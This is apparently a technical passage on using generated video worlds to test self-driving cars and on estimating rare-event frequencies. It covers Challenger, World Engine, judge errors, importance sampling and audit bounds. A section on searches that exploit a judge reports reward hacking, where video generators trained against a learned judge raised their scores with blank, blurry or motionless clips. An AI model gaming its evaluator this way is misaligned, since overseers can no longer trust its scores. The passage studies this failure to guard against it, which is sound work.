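*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduces a generator built by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo started with Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck that faces the wrong way and blocks the road.

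Waymo's engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can change what the car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have driven on in a situation where it gave way.
- **Layout.** They can place other road users, redraw the road and set the traffic lights.
- **Text.** They can change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entire scene.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same scene. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo expects its work with Google DeepMind to help it expand to more markets.

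Waymo gives no rates for these scenes, and a demonstration doesn't need them. An engineer who prompts for an elephant wants one in every run. If an elephant appears in 95% of runs, that figure measures how well the model follows prompts, not how often elephants appear on real roads.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar generator, OmniDreams, which it trained on 21,000 hours of driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a closed loop in which a driving model chooses an action, a conventional simulator called AlpaSim updates the positions of everything on the road, and OmniDreams draws the next few camera frames. The driving model then reacts to those frames. OmniDreams draws each set of frames from the simulator's positions, the preceding frames and a text prompt, which can turn a clear day into a snowy night. Running on 16 NVIDIA processors, it generates four camera views at 105 frames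 per second each.

NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, to find out whether tests in generated video can be trusted. It ran four drivers through 501 scenes in both simulators, and the drivers ranked in the same order in each. This is encouraging but not a hard test. Three of the four drivers were the same model with four, two and one cameras, and we would expect it to drive worse with fewer cameras. The scenes also came from recordings, which NuRec needs, so the agreement doesn't show that OmniDreams would give the correct ranking in a storm created by a prompt.

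### Challenger: a search for awkward traffic

With both of these generators, an engineer has to think of the rare scene first. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for one, starting from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second recorded drives.

1. Pick one nearby vehicle at random as the attacker. All other road users keep their recorded movements.
2. Draw a batch of possible paths for the attacker from a diffusion model trained on real driving.
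3. Simulate each path with a simple physical model of the vehicle, since the attacker may be unable to follow it exactly.
4. Score the results. A path earns points for coming close to the tested car and loses points for leaving the road or hitting anything.
5. Copy the better paths, add some noise, let the diffusion model remove it, and return to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best path.
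6. Discard the scene if the attacker hits anything, or if the tested car could not have got through safely on its recorded route.
7. Turn the remaining scenes into video from six cameras.

Generating video takes a lot of compute, so Challenger does it only after the search ends. The check in step 6 also removes many of the unavoidable crashes that were a problem in adaptive stress testing.

Xu and colleagues tested four driving models that each use camera images to plan a path for the next three seconds. The table gives the share of plans that would hit something, averaged over the three seconds.

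| Driving model | Recorded video | Same scenes, generated video | Challenger scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Collisions were 10 to 27 times as common in Challenger's scenes as in the recorded video. The middle column is the fairer baseline because the generated video is slightly harder for the models even when the traffic is unchanged. Compared with that baseline, collisions were 7 to 19 times as common.

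The score raises the collision rate more than the repeated rounds do. In a smaller test with UniAD on 20 scenes, the collision rate was 6.17% with the full method, 3.49% without the repeated rounds and 0.13% without the score. The search never runs the driving models, so it can't tailor the traffic to one model's weaknesses. Scenes in which one model failed often made the others fail too.

The tests are *open-loop*, meaning the video is finished before the driving model sees it. A plan that ends in a collision counts as a failure even if the model would have braked half a second later, and small steering errors cannot build up into a crash. Xu and colleagues name closed-loop testing as future work.

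In the later published version of *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend the method for audits before deployment and for gathering evidence for safety arguments. It can support the argument that a car copes with a sudden cut-in. But the search copies and alters paths without keeping importance weights, so the 3.95% figure for UniAD describes only the 156 constructed scenes and can't be converted into a crash rate.

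### World Engine: training on synthesized failures

*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that looks for scenes where a particular driving model fails and uses them to improve that model. The system first trains the model to imitate human drivers and runs it on recorded scenes. Whenever the model hits something or leaves the road, the system rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images, so it can show the scene from new viewpoints. A diffusion model then generates new movements for the surrounding traffic, including sudden lane changes. One recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations.

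The driving model trains in these scenes with reinforcement learning. It gets rewards for safety, comfort and progress, and a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. Training also includes ordinary recordings so that the model doesn't lose its ability to drive normally.

In the main experiment, they trained the model on about 52,000 scenes from the public nuPlan dataset and identified 5,340 of them as "long-tail" scenes. These scenes are hard for the model, but at about 10% of the data they are not rare enough to count as tail worlds. The test used 288 hard, four-second scenes that the model had not trained on. A run succeeds if the car neither crashes nor leaves the road. Higher is better for all three measures in the table.

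| Further training | Success | Progress along the route | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recordings of hard scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of hard scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive hard scenes, recorded or simple traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Interactive hard scenes, generated traffic (full method) | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

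The full method cut failures from 26% to 11%. Training on synthetic replays reduced failures nearly as much, but the car made much less progress, so it probably avoided many crashes by driving too cautiously. Adding generated traffic also lowered progress, from 56.7 to 47.7, so some of its benefit may have the same cause. The test also ran in World Engine's own simulator, which gives an advantage to a model trained there.

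The model improved with this method beat one trained on twice as many recorded scenes. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that matching its closed-loop gains with recordings alone would take 10 to 14 times as much data.

They then applied World Engine to a Huawei driving system already trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. For the extra training, they mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In 643 simulated tests in which another vehicle cuts in, collisions fell by 45.5%, the largest of six reported improvements. Collisions at intersections fell by 24.1%, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%, and collisions with moving objects in 10,986 ordinary tests by 13.2%.

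The 45.5% reduction could be a fall from 110 collisions to 60 or from 11 to 6, and the smaller fall could easily be luck. The reduction also applies only to cut-ins. If cut-ins caused a tenth of all collisions on the road and the simulated gain carried over fully, it would prevent about 4.5% of all collisions.

The road tests add little evidence that the improved model is better. It drove about 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention, while the original model needed one intervention. By the rule of three, 200 km without an intervention is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 67 km. If the two models were equally good and drove equally far, a single intervention would happen with the original model half the time.

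World Engine finds its failures in recordings of real traffic, so an engineer can count how many recorded scenes defeat the driving model and get some indication of how often it fails. The variations created by the diffusion model don't provide this information, because nobody calculates how likely each one is. The researchers acknowledge that World Engine can't reach a kind of failure that never appears in the recordings. Text prompts can, but they give no indication of how often such failures would occur.

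### How often anyone uses the prompt

In the notation for world generators, a prompt c and random numbers z together determine a world. Let u(c) be the share of all sessions that use prompt c, and let r(c) be the probability that this prompt produces the tail world when the random numbers vary. The overall rate is the sum over all prompts:

p = u(c₁)·r(c₁) + u(c₂)·r(c₂) + …

A search over prompts looks for a large r(c). Suppose it finds a prompt that produces the tail world in 20% of runs. The searcher can confirm this cheaply, because 100 runs with fresh random numbers measure the 20% to within about 4 percentage points either way. What the prompt contributes to the overall rate depends on how many people use it:

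| Share of sessions that use the prompt | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in 10 million |
| 1 in a thousand | 2 in 10,000 |

The contributions differ by a factor of 1,000, but the searcher's 100 runs would look the same in both cases. More runs would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish the two cases.

A single prompt gives only a lower bound on p, as the most likely failing path does in adaptive stress testing. Suppose the found prompt has a share of one in a million, and all other prompts together produce the same tail world once in 100,000 sessions. Blocking the found prompt then removes only about 2% of the tail worlds.

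A company that runs a generator can look up u(c) in its records, but it has to decide what counts as the same prompt. A prompt of several paragraphs may never recur word for word, even if thousands of users ask for much the same thing in other words. The company therefore has to group prompts by meaning and measure r over the group. The result will probably be lower than the searcher's 20%, because the search selected its wording to produce the event. If a million logged sessions contain no prompt from the group, the rule of three puts the group's share of sessions below 3 in a million. Even at a rate of 20%, the group would then produce the event in at most 6 in 10 million sessions.

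For a self-driving car, this still gives the wrong frequency, because the prompts in Waymo's records reflect what its engineers want to test, while the risk to passengers depends on what happens on roads. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of generated tornadoes, and real cars meet a tornado once in 100 million miles. Tornadoes then cause one crash in 500 million miles, if the generated ones are realistic. The 20% comes from the generator, but the rate of meeting tornadoes has to come from weather records and mileage. The cross-entropy studies could get such rates from their traffic recordings, at least for common behaviour.

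### Probabilities for outcomes

Wu, Luo and colleagues make the same argument about events within a scene in their October 2026 survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, writing that "prompting fixes which failures appear but not their frequencies". For example, when a car approaches a pedestrian, the pedestrian may wait, cross after the car has passed, or step into its path. A generator can show the pedestrian stepping into the car's path on request, and a developer can use the clip for training. But to decide whether to slow down, a car needs the probability that the pedestrian will step out.

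One proposal is to build generators that assign *calibrated* probabilities to outcomes. If a calibrated generator gives pedestrians a 10% chance of stepping out in some set of situations, about 10% of them do. The probabilities would have to come from observed event rates or from a simulator with justifiable assumptions. Variety alone is not enough, because a generator can produce every outcome but in the wrong proportions.

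To test calibration, Wu and colleagues recommend *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If pedestrians step out 10% of the time, a forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% has one of 0.25. Many existing tests instead draw several futures and score only the one closest to reality. Wu and colleagues object that a generator can give the true outcome far too little probability and still score well if it produces that outcome once.

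Calibration is hardest to check for rare events, where it matters most. If an event happens once in 100,000 situations, a forecast of zero has a squared penalty only one ten-billionth higher than that of the correct forecast. Measuring the real rate to within 10% by counting takes about 10 million comparable situations. Wu and colleagues say that the sample size should suit the rarity of the event, and they describe testing long sequences that depend on the car's actions as an open problem.

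Calibrated outcomes would supply only one of the two factors in each term of the sum. A generator might correctly predict how often pedestrians step out in a given situation, but the crash rate also depends on how often cars get into that situation. For purely imaginary worlds, there are no records to calibrate against, such as how often ghosts should appear in gardens, so the only meaningful rate is how often users encounter them.

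### Why most alarms are false

Every count also depends on the judge that decides which worlds are of the kind sought. Suppose a tail world appears once in 100,000 worlds, and the judge detects every one but mistakenly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary worlds. In a random audit of a million worlds, it would flag about 10 tail worlds and about 1,000 ordinary ones. About 99% of the flagged worlds would be false alarms, and an auditor who trusted the judge would report a rate about 100 times too high.

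Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the auditor knows their rate almost exactly. If the auditor expects 990 false alarms instead of 1,000, the corrected count is 20 instead of 10, so a 1% error in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate. Having people inspect everything the judge flags is better. In this example they would watch 1,010 two-minute sessions, which would take 34 hours, while watching all million sessions would take nearly four years. They would still miss any tail world that the judge failed to flag.

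A good prompt can make tail worlds more common, but it may also raise the false-alarm rate. If 20% of its worlds are of the kind sought, 1,000 runs contain 200 tail worlds and, if the false-alarm rate stays the same, about one false alarm. But a prompt for a misty garden full of pale statues will probably produce more ghosts than an ordinary garden prompt, and also more things that a judge mistakes for ghosts.

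Challenger and World Engine avoid part of this difficulty because they detect collisions from the vehicles' positions. The generated images may still not match those positions, and the car could then hit a vehicle that was never visible to it. As a partial check, NVIDIA runs standard vehicle and lane-marking detectors on the frames from OmniDreams. Anything that comes from the text prompt alone has no position in the simulator, so a judge has to find it in the images.

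### Measured errors of automated judges

The usual automated judge is a *vision-language model*, which takes images and a question and outputs a text answer. *M4World* (2026) uses one to check simple properties of generated driving scenes, such as whether it is sunny. It is much harder to judge whether a scene obeys the laws of physics.

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models detect obvious physical errors, such as objects passing through each other. They showed 16 untrained viewers and ten models an equal mix of real videos and generated videos with clear errors. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the faulty third-person videos and 90% of the faulty first-person ones.

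The researchers also compared viewers and models by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a judge that guesses.

| Point of view | Untrained viewers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the action | 25 to 37 points | 19 points |
| Of the person acting | 48 to 62 points | 10 points |

The range for viewers covers the five video generators tested. People did better than the models but were far from perfect, even though the researchers had picked videos with clear errors. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

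An audit that finds no tail worlds is weaker evidence when the judge misses this many. If the judge detects only 10% of tail worlds and flags none in a sample of a thousand worlds, the audit rules out only tail-world rates above 3%.

The wording of the question strongly affects how well a model judges a video's physical plausibility. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 439 generated robot videos and tested ten openly available models against them. Each model was scored on how often it ranked a randomly chosen good video above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 50%. Many models scored close to 50% when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible. Eight of the ten improved when the question listed specific errors, such as objects that vanish or float. The best went from 55% to 75% on videos whose prompts matched what the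 first frame showed.

That is a large gain, but a judge at 75% is of little use for finding very rare worlds. If it recognised tail worlds equally well, it would rank a quarter of all ordinary worlds above a typical tail world. An inspector auditing a million worlds, starting with the most suspicious, would see about 250,000 ordinary ones before reaching a typical tail world.

Adding simple measurements of motion also raised the models' average score for detecting physical errors from 58% to 72%. The measurements alone reached 70%, so the models contributed little to that result.

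Milkey and colleagues also found that generators often fail to apply properties that are stated in the prompt but not visible in the first frame. For example, tea described as thick as molasses poured like water. Of 47 such videos that looked plausible to people, 34 did not reflect the stated property. One generator, whose robots often hardly moved, produced 21 of the 34. Driving scenes may have the same problem. A prompt for black ice could produce a road that looks icy and a car that brakes as if the road were dry, and the car would then wrongly appear to cope well with ice in the test.

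None of these tests is large enough for rare events. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 ordinary videos. *PhysicsLENS* had 439 videos, and *Physion-Eval* had about 12,000 judgments from its untrained viewers.

### When a search exploits the judge

In a random audit, the judge's mistakes appear at their natural rate. A targeted search looks for worlds that the judge accepts, and it can't distinguish tail worlds from false alarms. In the example with 1,000 false alarms for every 10 tail worlds, the ideal proposal for accepted worlds would be 99% false alarms. Importance weights don't correct this. The weighted estimate would be very precise, but it would converge on the rate at which the judge raises an alarm, about 1 in 1,000.

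A search that ranks worlds by score may do worse still, because the highest scores may belong to worlds that no ordinary user would get. *CoRe* (2026) put similar pressure on a video generator by training it to raise its score from a fixed, learned judge. Over 1,000 training steps, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 68 to 64. This run also kept training the generator on its original task to restrain it. Without that restraint, the score rose quickly, but the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

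*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists similar cases in which generators learned to get high scores from a judge by producing blank images, blurry frames or clips without motion. People can also score such outputs too highly. In *PhysicsLENS*, human raters gave a nearly motionless video the top rating for plausibility, because a robot that does nothing doesn't violate the laws of physics.

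A search over prompts leaves the generator unchanged, so unlike training, it can reach only worlds that the generator already makes. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it can still find many false alarms, and a longer search will find more convincing ones. Judges trained on human ratings can be exploited in the same way. *WorldLens* (2025) trains one on ratings of generated driving videos and suggests using it as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports a judge of driving decisions that agrees with human preferences in 76% of ambiguous cases, which leaves 24% that an optimiser could exploit.

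Wu and colleagues warn that learned judges can inherit the blind spots of the models they are derived from, and want developers to check them against human ratings. For a targeted search, that check has to use worlds the search itself produced, because a judge that misjudges one in 1,000 ordinary worlds may be wrong about most of the worlds the search ranks highest.

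## What the worlds found by search show about frequency

Suppose a search has found several worlds of the kind sought, and people have watched them and ruled out false alarms. What we can learn from them about frequency depends on how the searcher found them and what the searcher knew about ordinary use.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues tested an automated car that follows a human driver. The table compares their search with twelve others.

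| Search | What it varied | Base distribution | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues, highway | Traffic behaviour and starting positions | Partly fitted to recordings, partly assumed | Kept | Probability |
| Feng and colleagues, highway | Manoeuvres at critical moments | Fitted to driving records | Kept | Probability |
| Arief and colleagues, following a car | Accelerations of the car in front | Assumed | Kept | Upper and lower bounds on a probability |
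| Subedi and colleagues, heatwaves | Noise at each denoising step | Known exactly | Kept | Probability |
| Yang and colleagues, language models | Text | Known exactly | Kept | Probability |
| Lee and colleagues, aircraft | Pilots' commands | Fitted to radar recordings | None | Most likely example found |
| Koren and colleagues, pedestrian crossing | Pedestrians' movements and sensor errors | Chosen by hand | None | Most likely example found |
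| Wang and colleagues, intersection | Sensor errors | Assumed | None | Many examples, roughly in natural proportions |
| Khandait and colleagues, vehicles | Test inputs | Not used | None | Example |
| BasinLens, pushing a block | Starting positions on a grid | Unknown | None | Example, rerun with fresh seeds |
| Challenger, city traffic | Path of one vehicle | Recorded drives, without probabilities | None | Examples |
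| World Engine, city traffic | Traffic in recorded scenes | Recorded scenes, without probabilities for the variations | None | Examples for training |
| Waymo, driving scenes | Prompts | Unknown | None | Examples |

Every search that ended in a probability or a bound had a formula for its base distribution, but a formula alone is not enough. Although Lee and colleagues had a likelihood for every pilot command, their tree search picks seeds in response to earlier results and keeps the best run. Nobody can calculate how likely the search was to produce that run, so the denominator of its importance weight is unknown.

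### What each kind of result supports

A single unweighted example shows that the event can happen. Rerunning it with fresh seeds also gives a conditional rate. In one test, *Where World Models Break* changed only the agent's starting position and compared the new start with the original over 64 pairs of runs. In 63 pairs, the world model predicted that the block would end relatively further from the goal with the new start. The effect is nearly certain given that start, but could still be very rare if agents almost never begin there. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that finding a prompt that breaks a language model's safeguards doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

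BasinLens recommends publishing each failure with the search budget, the error measure, the result on fresh seeds and the behaviour of nearby inputs. From these, a reader can tell whether the failure is repeatable. To work out how often it occurs, the reader would also need the probability of the input.

If individual paths have nonzero probability, the probability of the most likely path found by adaptive stress testing is a lower bound on p, the probability of the event. A weighted sample is more informative because it estimates the probability of whatever part of the event the proposal covers. Xu (2026) proves in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* that if the proposal reaches only a share s of the event's probability, the weighted estimate averages s × p.

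A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound on p unless the searcher knows its coverage. For example, 45% of the 64-input BasinLens searches found no input above the threshold, although the grid contained some. If ten independent searches of that kind all failed, we could nearly rule out such inputs, because if they existed, all ten searches would fail only 0.04% of the time. But this argument uses the method's success rate, which the researchers knew only from running it many times on a grid where such inputs exist, and which nobody knows for a new generator. Coverage is also known if the search is exhaustive, as when Aguilar Martín checked every reachable position in tic-tac-toe.

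### Missing half of an event

In the earlier example, the event is a standard normal number above 4 or below −4, which has a probability of about 6.3 in 100,000. The searcher knows only about the positive side and draws 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution centred at 4.

About 5,000 of the draws are hits. The weighted estimate is about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 2% of that value. The estimate is half the true probability, which can't be detected from the small standard error.

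The estimate is technically unbiased, because the proposal can produce numbers below −4, but it does so only about once in 1.6 million billion draws, so in practice nobody will see one. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 26 billion, and a sample of 10,000 that contained it would give an absurd estimate, putting the probability of the event above two million.

Arief and colleagues prove a more general result. They estimate the probability of drawing a number above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, using a proposal centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error measured from the sample almost always grows much more slowly. If k is less than 1, the searcher has missed the more probable side. With γ = 4 and k = 3/4, the event includes all numbers below −3, which are 43 times as probable as numbers above 4. The searcher would again report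 a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with an error of 2%, but the true probability would be 44 times as high. A random audit would do much better here, since 2,200 ordinary draws have about a 95% chance of including a number below −3.

They also tested several methods on a pair of normal random variables, with a rare region that had two most likely points. A cross-entropy search limited to one normal distribution found only one point and gave estimates about 50% too low, yet its measured relative error was below 5% for all but the rarest version of the event. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low, while a cross-entropy search with two normal distributions did well. Arief and Bai (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, repeat the warning that diagnostics may not detect such underestimation.

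### Why the effective sample size looks healthy

A careful searcher would also check the effective sample size, but this can't reveal that the search missed one side of the event. In the two-sided example, the 5,000 hits have an effective sample size of about 1,800, which looks adequate, but it would be exactly the same if the event consisted only of numbers above 4.

In a more extreme case from Xu, the target was a mixture of eight well-separated normal distributions in 16 dimensions, and the sampler reproduced one of them exactly. Its effective sample size was between 98% and nearly 100% of the number of draws, even though it missed 87% of the target. The weights were nearly equal because the sampler's density was proportional to the target's within the part it covered. Neural samplers that had learned two of the eight distributions had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% while missing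 78% to 87% of the target.

When a proposal samples every part of the event but in the wrong proportions, the weights differ and the effective sample size falls. On average, the weights already correct for the wrong proportions.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace some of the formula's weaknesses to its derivation. The original definition depends on the quantity the searcher wants to estimate, but the usual formula leaves that quantity out. The formula also never gives less than 1, even when the variance is infinite. Methods such as DireSMC copy promising runs and then make all the weights equal. Right after this step, the formula returns the full number of runs, even if they are all copies of one run. Subedi and colleagues therefore make small random changes to the copies so that they differ.

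Xu proposes searching for the missing parts separately, by starting many optimisations from scattered points. Each climbs to a nearby peak of the target density. The height and curvature of a peak give an approximate probability for the region around it, which Xu compares with how often the sampler goes there. On synthetic targets, the method used 2.7% as much computation as training the sampler and estimated the missing share to within 0.001.

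If a single start reaches a peak with probability α, all R starts miss it with probability (1 − α)^R, so the search can miss a peak just as a random audit can miss a tail world. In one run with 32 starts, the search found only four of eight peaks. Comparing it with a search from 8 starts did not reveal the missing peaks, because both had found the same four. The method also requires a smooth density, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict gives it no gradient to follow.

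Xu proves that no finite number of such queries can certify that every peak has been found, because another may lie far from every point examined. A random audit can put an upper bound on the probability of an unknown failure mode, wherever it lies, though it can't show that no such mode exists.

### Keeping a tenth of the draws ordinary

In a *defensive mixture*, the searcher takes most draws from the proposal and the rest from the base distribution. With 10% base draws, the density of the mixture is 0.9q(x) + 0.1f(x), and the importance weight is

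w(x) = f(x) / (0.9q(x) + 0.1f(x)) ≤ 10

The denominator is always at least a tenth of the numerator, so no weight can exceed 10. In general, no weight can exceed one divided by the share of base draws. This protection requires only slightly more draws, about 510 instead of 450 to estimate the probability of a number above 4 with a relative error of 10%.

In the two-sided example, the cap prevents the absurd weights but usually doesn't reveal the missing side. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,000 base draws, each with a 3.2 in 100,000 chance of falling below −4. In 97% of samples none does, and the estimate is still half the true value. In the other 3%, a single hit with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 16 times the true value. The searcher would notice that something was wrong, since all the other hits have weights below 0.0004. A 95% chance of getting such a hit requires about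 950,000 draws, because only a tenth of them are base draws.

A component with heavy tails, like the one Gao and Karniadakis add to the cross-entropy method, can explore further than base draws. Suppose the 10% came from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. About 78 of the 10,000 draws would then fall below −4, and the searcher would find the missing side at once. But this is easy in one dimension because there are only two directions to explore. With 10,000 noise numbers, such draws would scatter over an enormous space and probably miss a small region.

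### Upper bounds that allow for missed modes

Capped weights also make it possible to state an upper bound that allows for what the sample has missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, study sets of starting conditions from which a controlled system should behave safely. Engineers often calculate such a set with a simplified model. Dietrich and colleagues want to bound how often a start from the set fails in a more accurate one. They sample from a defensive mixture and prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

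m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here m is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of its N terms, and W is the cap on the weights. The last term allows for failures that have not appeared in the sample, so the bound holds even if the proposal has missed a failure mode, as long as the draws are independent and the searcher fixed the mixture beforehand.

For rare events, this allowance is large. At 95% confidence with W = 10, the last term alone is about 86/N, compared with 3/N for a random audit that finds nothing. In the two-sided example, 10,000 draws give an upper bound of about 0.9%, more than 130 times the true probability. A random audit of the same size that found nothing would give an upper bound of 0.03%. Using more base draws lowers the cap but leaves fewer draws for the search.

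Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on much more common failures. In one test, a simulated four-rotor drone broke its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and a confidence level of 99.9999%, the weighted upper bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one was 1.43%. The mixture contained 85% base draws, which were needed because the learned failure region didn't include every failure. The weighted bound also approached the true value faster in a test of cruise control, where about 0.85% of starts led to a collision. The weighted bound improved on the ordinary one in both tests, but ordinary sampling already works well at these failure rates.

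Arief and colleagues obtain useful bounds for much rarer events by making a stronger assumption. In their driving test, the car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, so 15 numbers describe a scenario. They assume that if one scenario causes a crash, so does any scenario that is at least as extreme in every number. One safe run then shows that all milder scenarios are safe too. Their method has these steps:

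1. Collect safe runs and crashes with any rare-event search.
2. Train a neural network to tell them apart. Then move its threshold until it calls a scenario safe only if one of the safe runs was at least as extreme.
3. Find the most likely point in each part of the remaining region, and centre a normal distribution on each of these points.
4. Draw from the mixture of these distributions and compute the weighted probability of the remaining region.

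The remaining region contains every crash, so its probability is an upper bound on the crash probability, apart from sampling error. The last step needs no simulator, because the network classifies each draw as inside or outside the region. In the test with two most likely points, the upper bound was valid even though the method started from cross-entropy samples that had found only one of them. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether one version of the car crashes less than once in 100 million runs would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling.

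The paper acknowledges that its driving test only comes close to meeting its assumption. Harder braking by the car in front is plausibly always more dangerous. The noise numbers of a world generator have no such order, because increasing one may change the colour of a flower or remove a ghost. The assumption might hold for a few quantities that a prompt can set, such as fog density in a driving scene.

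### Adding a random audit to a weighted search

An auditor can also put an upper limit on how often events missed by a search occur, without assuming anything about the event's shape. Suppose an agent is about to train in 10 million worlds. A sample of 10,000 random worlds contains no event of the kind sought, and a weighted search estimates that a known family of such events occurs in 3 of every 100,000 worlds.

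| Source of events | Evidence | Rate | Expected number in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known family | Weighted search | 3 in 100,000 | About 300 |
| Undiscovered families | Clean random audit | At most 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence | At most about 3,000 |

The two results are consistent, since the known family had a 74% chance of not appearing in the audit. The audit's limit covers all families together, so subtracting the known one leaves at most 2,700 events from undiscovered families, and there may well be none. If the search has a relative error of 10%, the known family will probably produce between 230 and 370 events.

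The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The audit worlds are independent draws from the same distribution as the training worlds, with the same generator, prompts, agent and session length.
- The auditor chose the size of the audit in advance. Someone who repeats audits until one comes out clean can't use the rule of three on the last one.
- The judge detects every event in the audit, including those unlike the known family.
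- The weights are correct, and the proposal covers the whole known family.

The range for the known family or the limit on the others could be wrong even if the other is right. To be 95% confident that both are correct, the auditor could calculate each at 97.5%, which raises the limit from 3,000 to about 3,700.

More searching within the known family makes the figure of 300 expected events more precise but doesn't change the limit of 3,000 on events outside it. Finding a second family with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would account for another 100 expected events and barely change the limit on the rest. To reduce that limit to 300, the auditor would need to run 100,000 random worlds without an event, which would take 139 days of two-minute sessions on one machine.

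The search gives the developers examples of problems to study and fix, which the audit alone would not have done. If they then change the generator to remove the known family, the old audit no longer applies, because the change may have introduced new problems.

A defensive mixture can provide both kinds of evidence. A search with 100,000 draws, 10% of them from the base distribution, includes a random audit of about 10,000 worlds. The searcher only has to record which draws came from the base distribution.

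### From the generator to the real world

For an agent that trains in generated worlds, the relevant frequency is how often the generator produces a world. Climate scientists and carmakers want to know the real-world frequency, which may be quite different.

The heatwave estimates of Subedi and colleagues apply to a diffusion model trained on the output of a single climate model, which only approximates the real climate. An error in either model could make a precise estimate wrong about real heatwaves. In their tests on a simple mixture of normal distributions, the error from using a limited number of denoising steps was also larger for rarer events. A generator that reproduces ordinary weather well may therefore be wrong about extremes.

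The conditions given to the generator can matter far more. In another experiment, Subedi and colleagues fixed a threshold for an extremely hot July and varied global warming. The probability of passing the threshold was about one in a million without warming, about one in 10,000 with 1.2°C, and nearly 100% with 4°C.

A very large sample doesn't remove this dependence. Wang and colleagues ran 707 million ordinary simulations of a car approaching from the south, a sample that would take about 2,700 years to produce with two-minute sessions of a world generator. They counted 1,028 collisions, so the sampling error of their rate is only about 3%. But they had set the sensor noise to a level that would produce a reasonable number of failures, so their rate applies to a car with that much noise. A real car's sensors may be much better.

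To convert a generated frequency into a real one, an engineer first needs exposure data, like the weather and mileage records in the tornado example. Suppose a car crashes in 6 of every 1,000 generated drives in rain and 1 of every 1,000 in dry weather. If half of the generated drives are in rain, the overall crash rate is 3.5 per 1,000. If only a tenth of real drives are in rain, the corrected rate is 1.5 per 1,000. As in importance sampling, the correction weights each situation by its share of real drives divided by its share of generated drives.

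The engineer also needs outcome data, which record how often each situation leads to a crash on real roads. If generated rain doesn't make the road slippery, the figure of 6 per 1,000 is wrong, and correcting the share of rainy drives won't fix it. Outcome data are scarcest for the worst events. Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at around 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is closer to the rate for fatal accidents than for all accidents. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

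Engineers can start by comparing how often more common events, such as hard braking and near misses, happen in real and generated drives. If these rates disagree, the crash rate is probably wrong too. Agreement is weaker evidence that the crash rate is right, because common events may have different causes from crashes. Wu and colleagues caution that agreement between simulated and real results provides assurance only under the conditions tested. They want developers to keep comparing predictions with real outcomes once a system is in use, and to intervene when the differences become too large.
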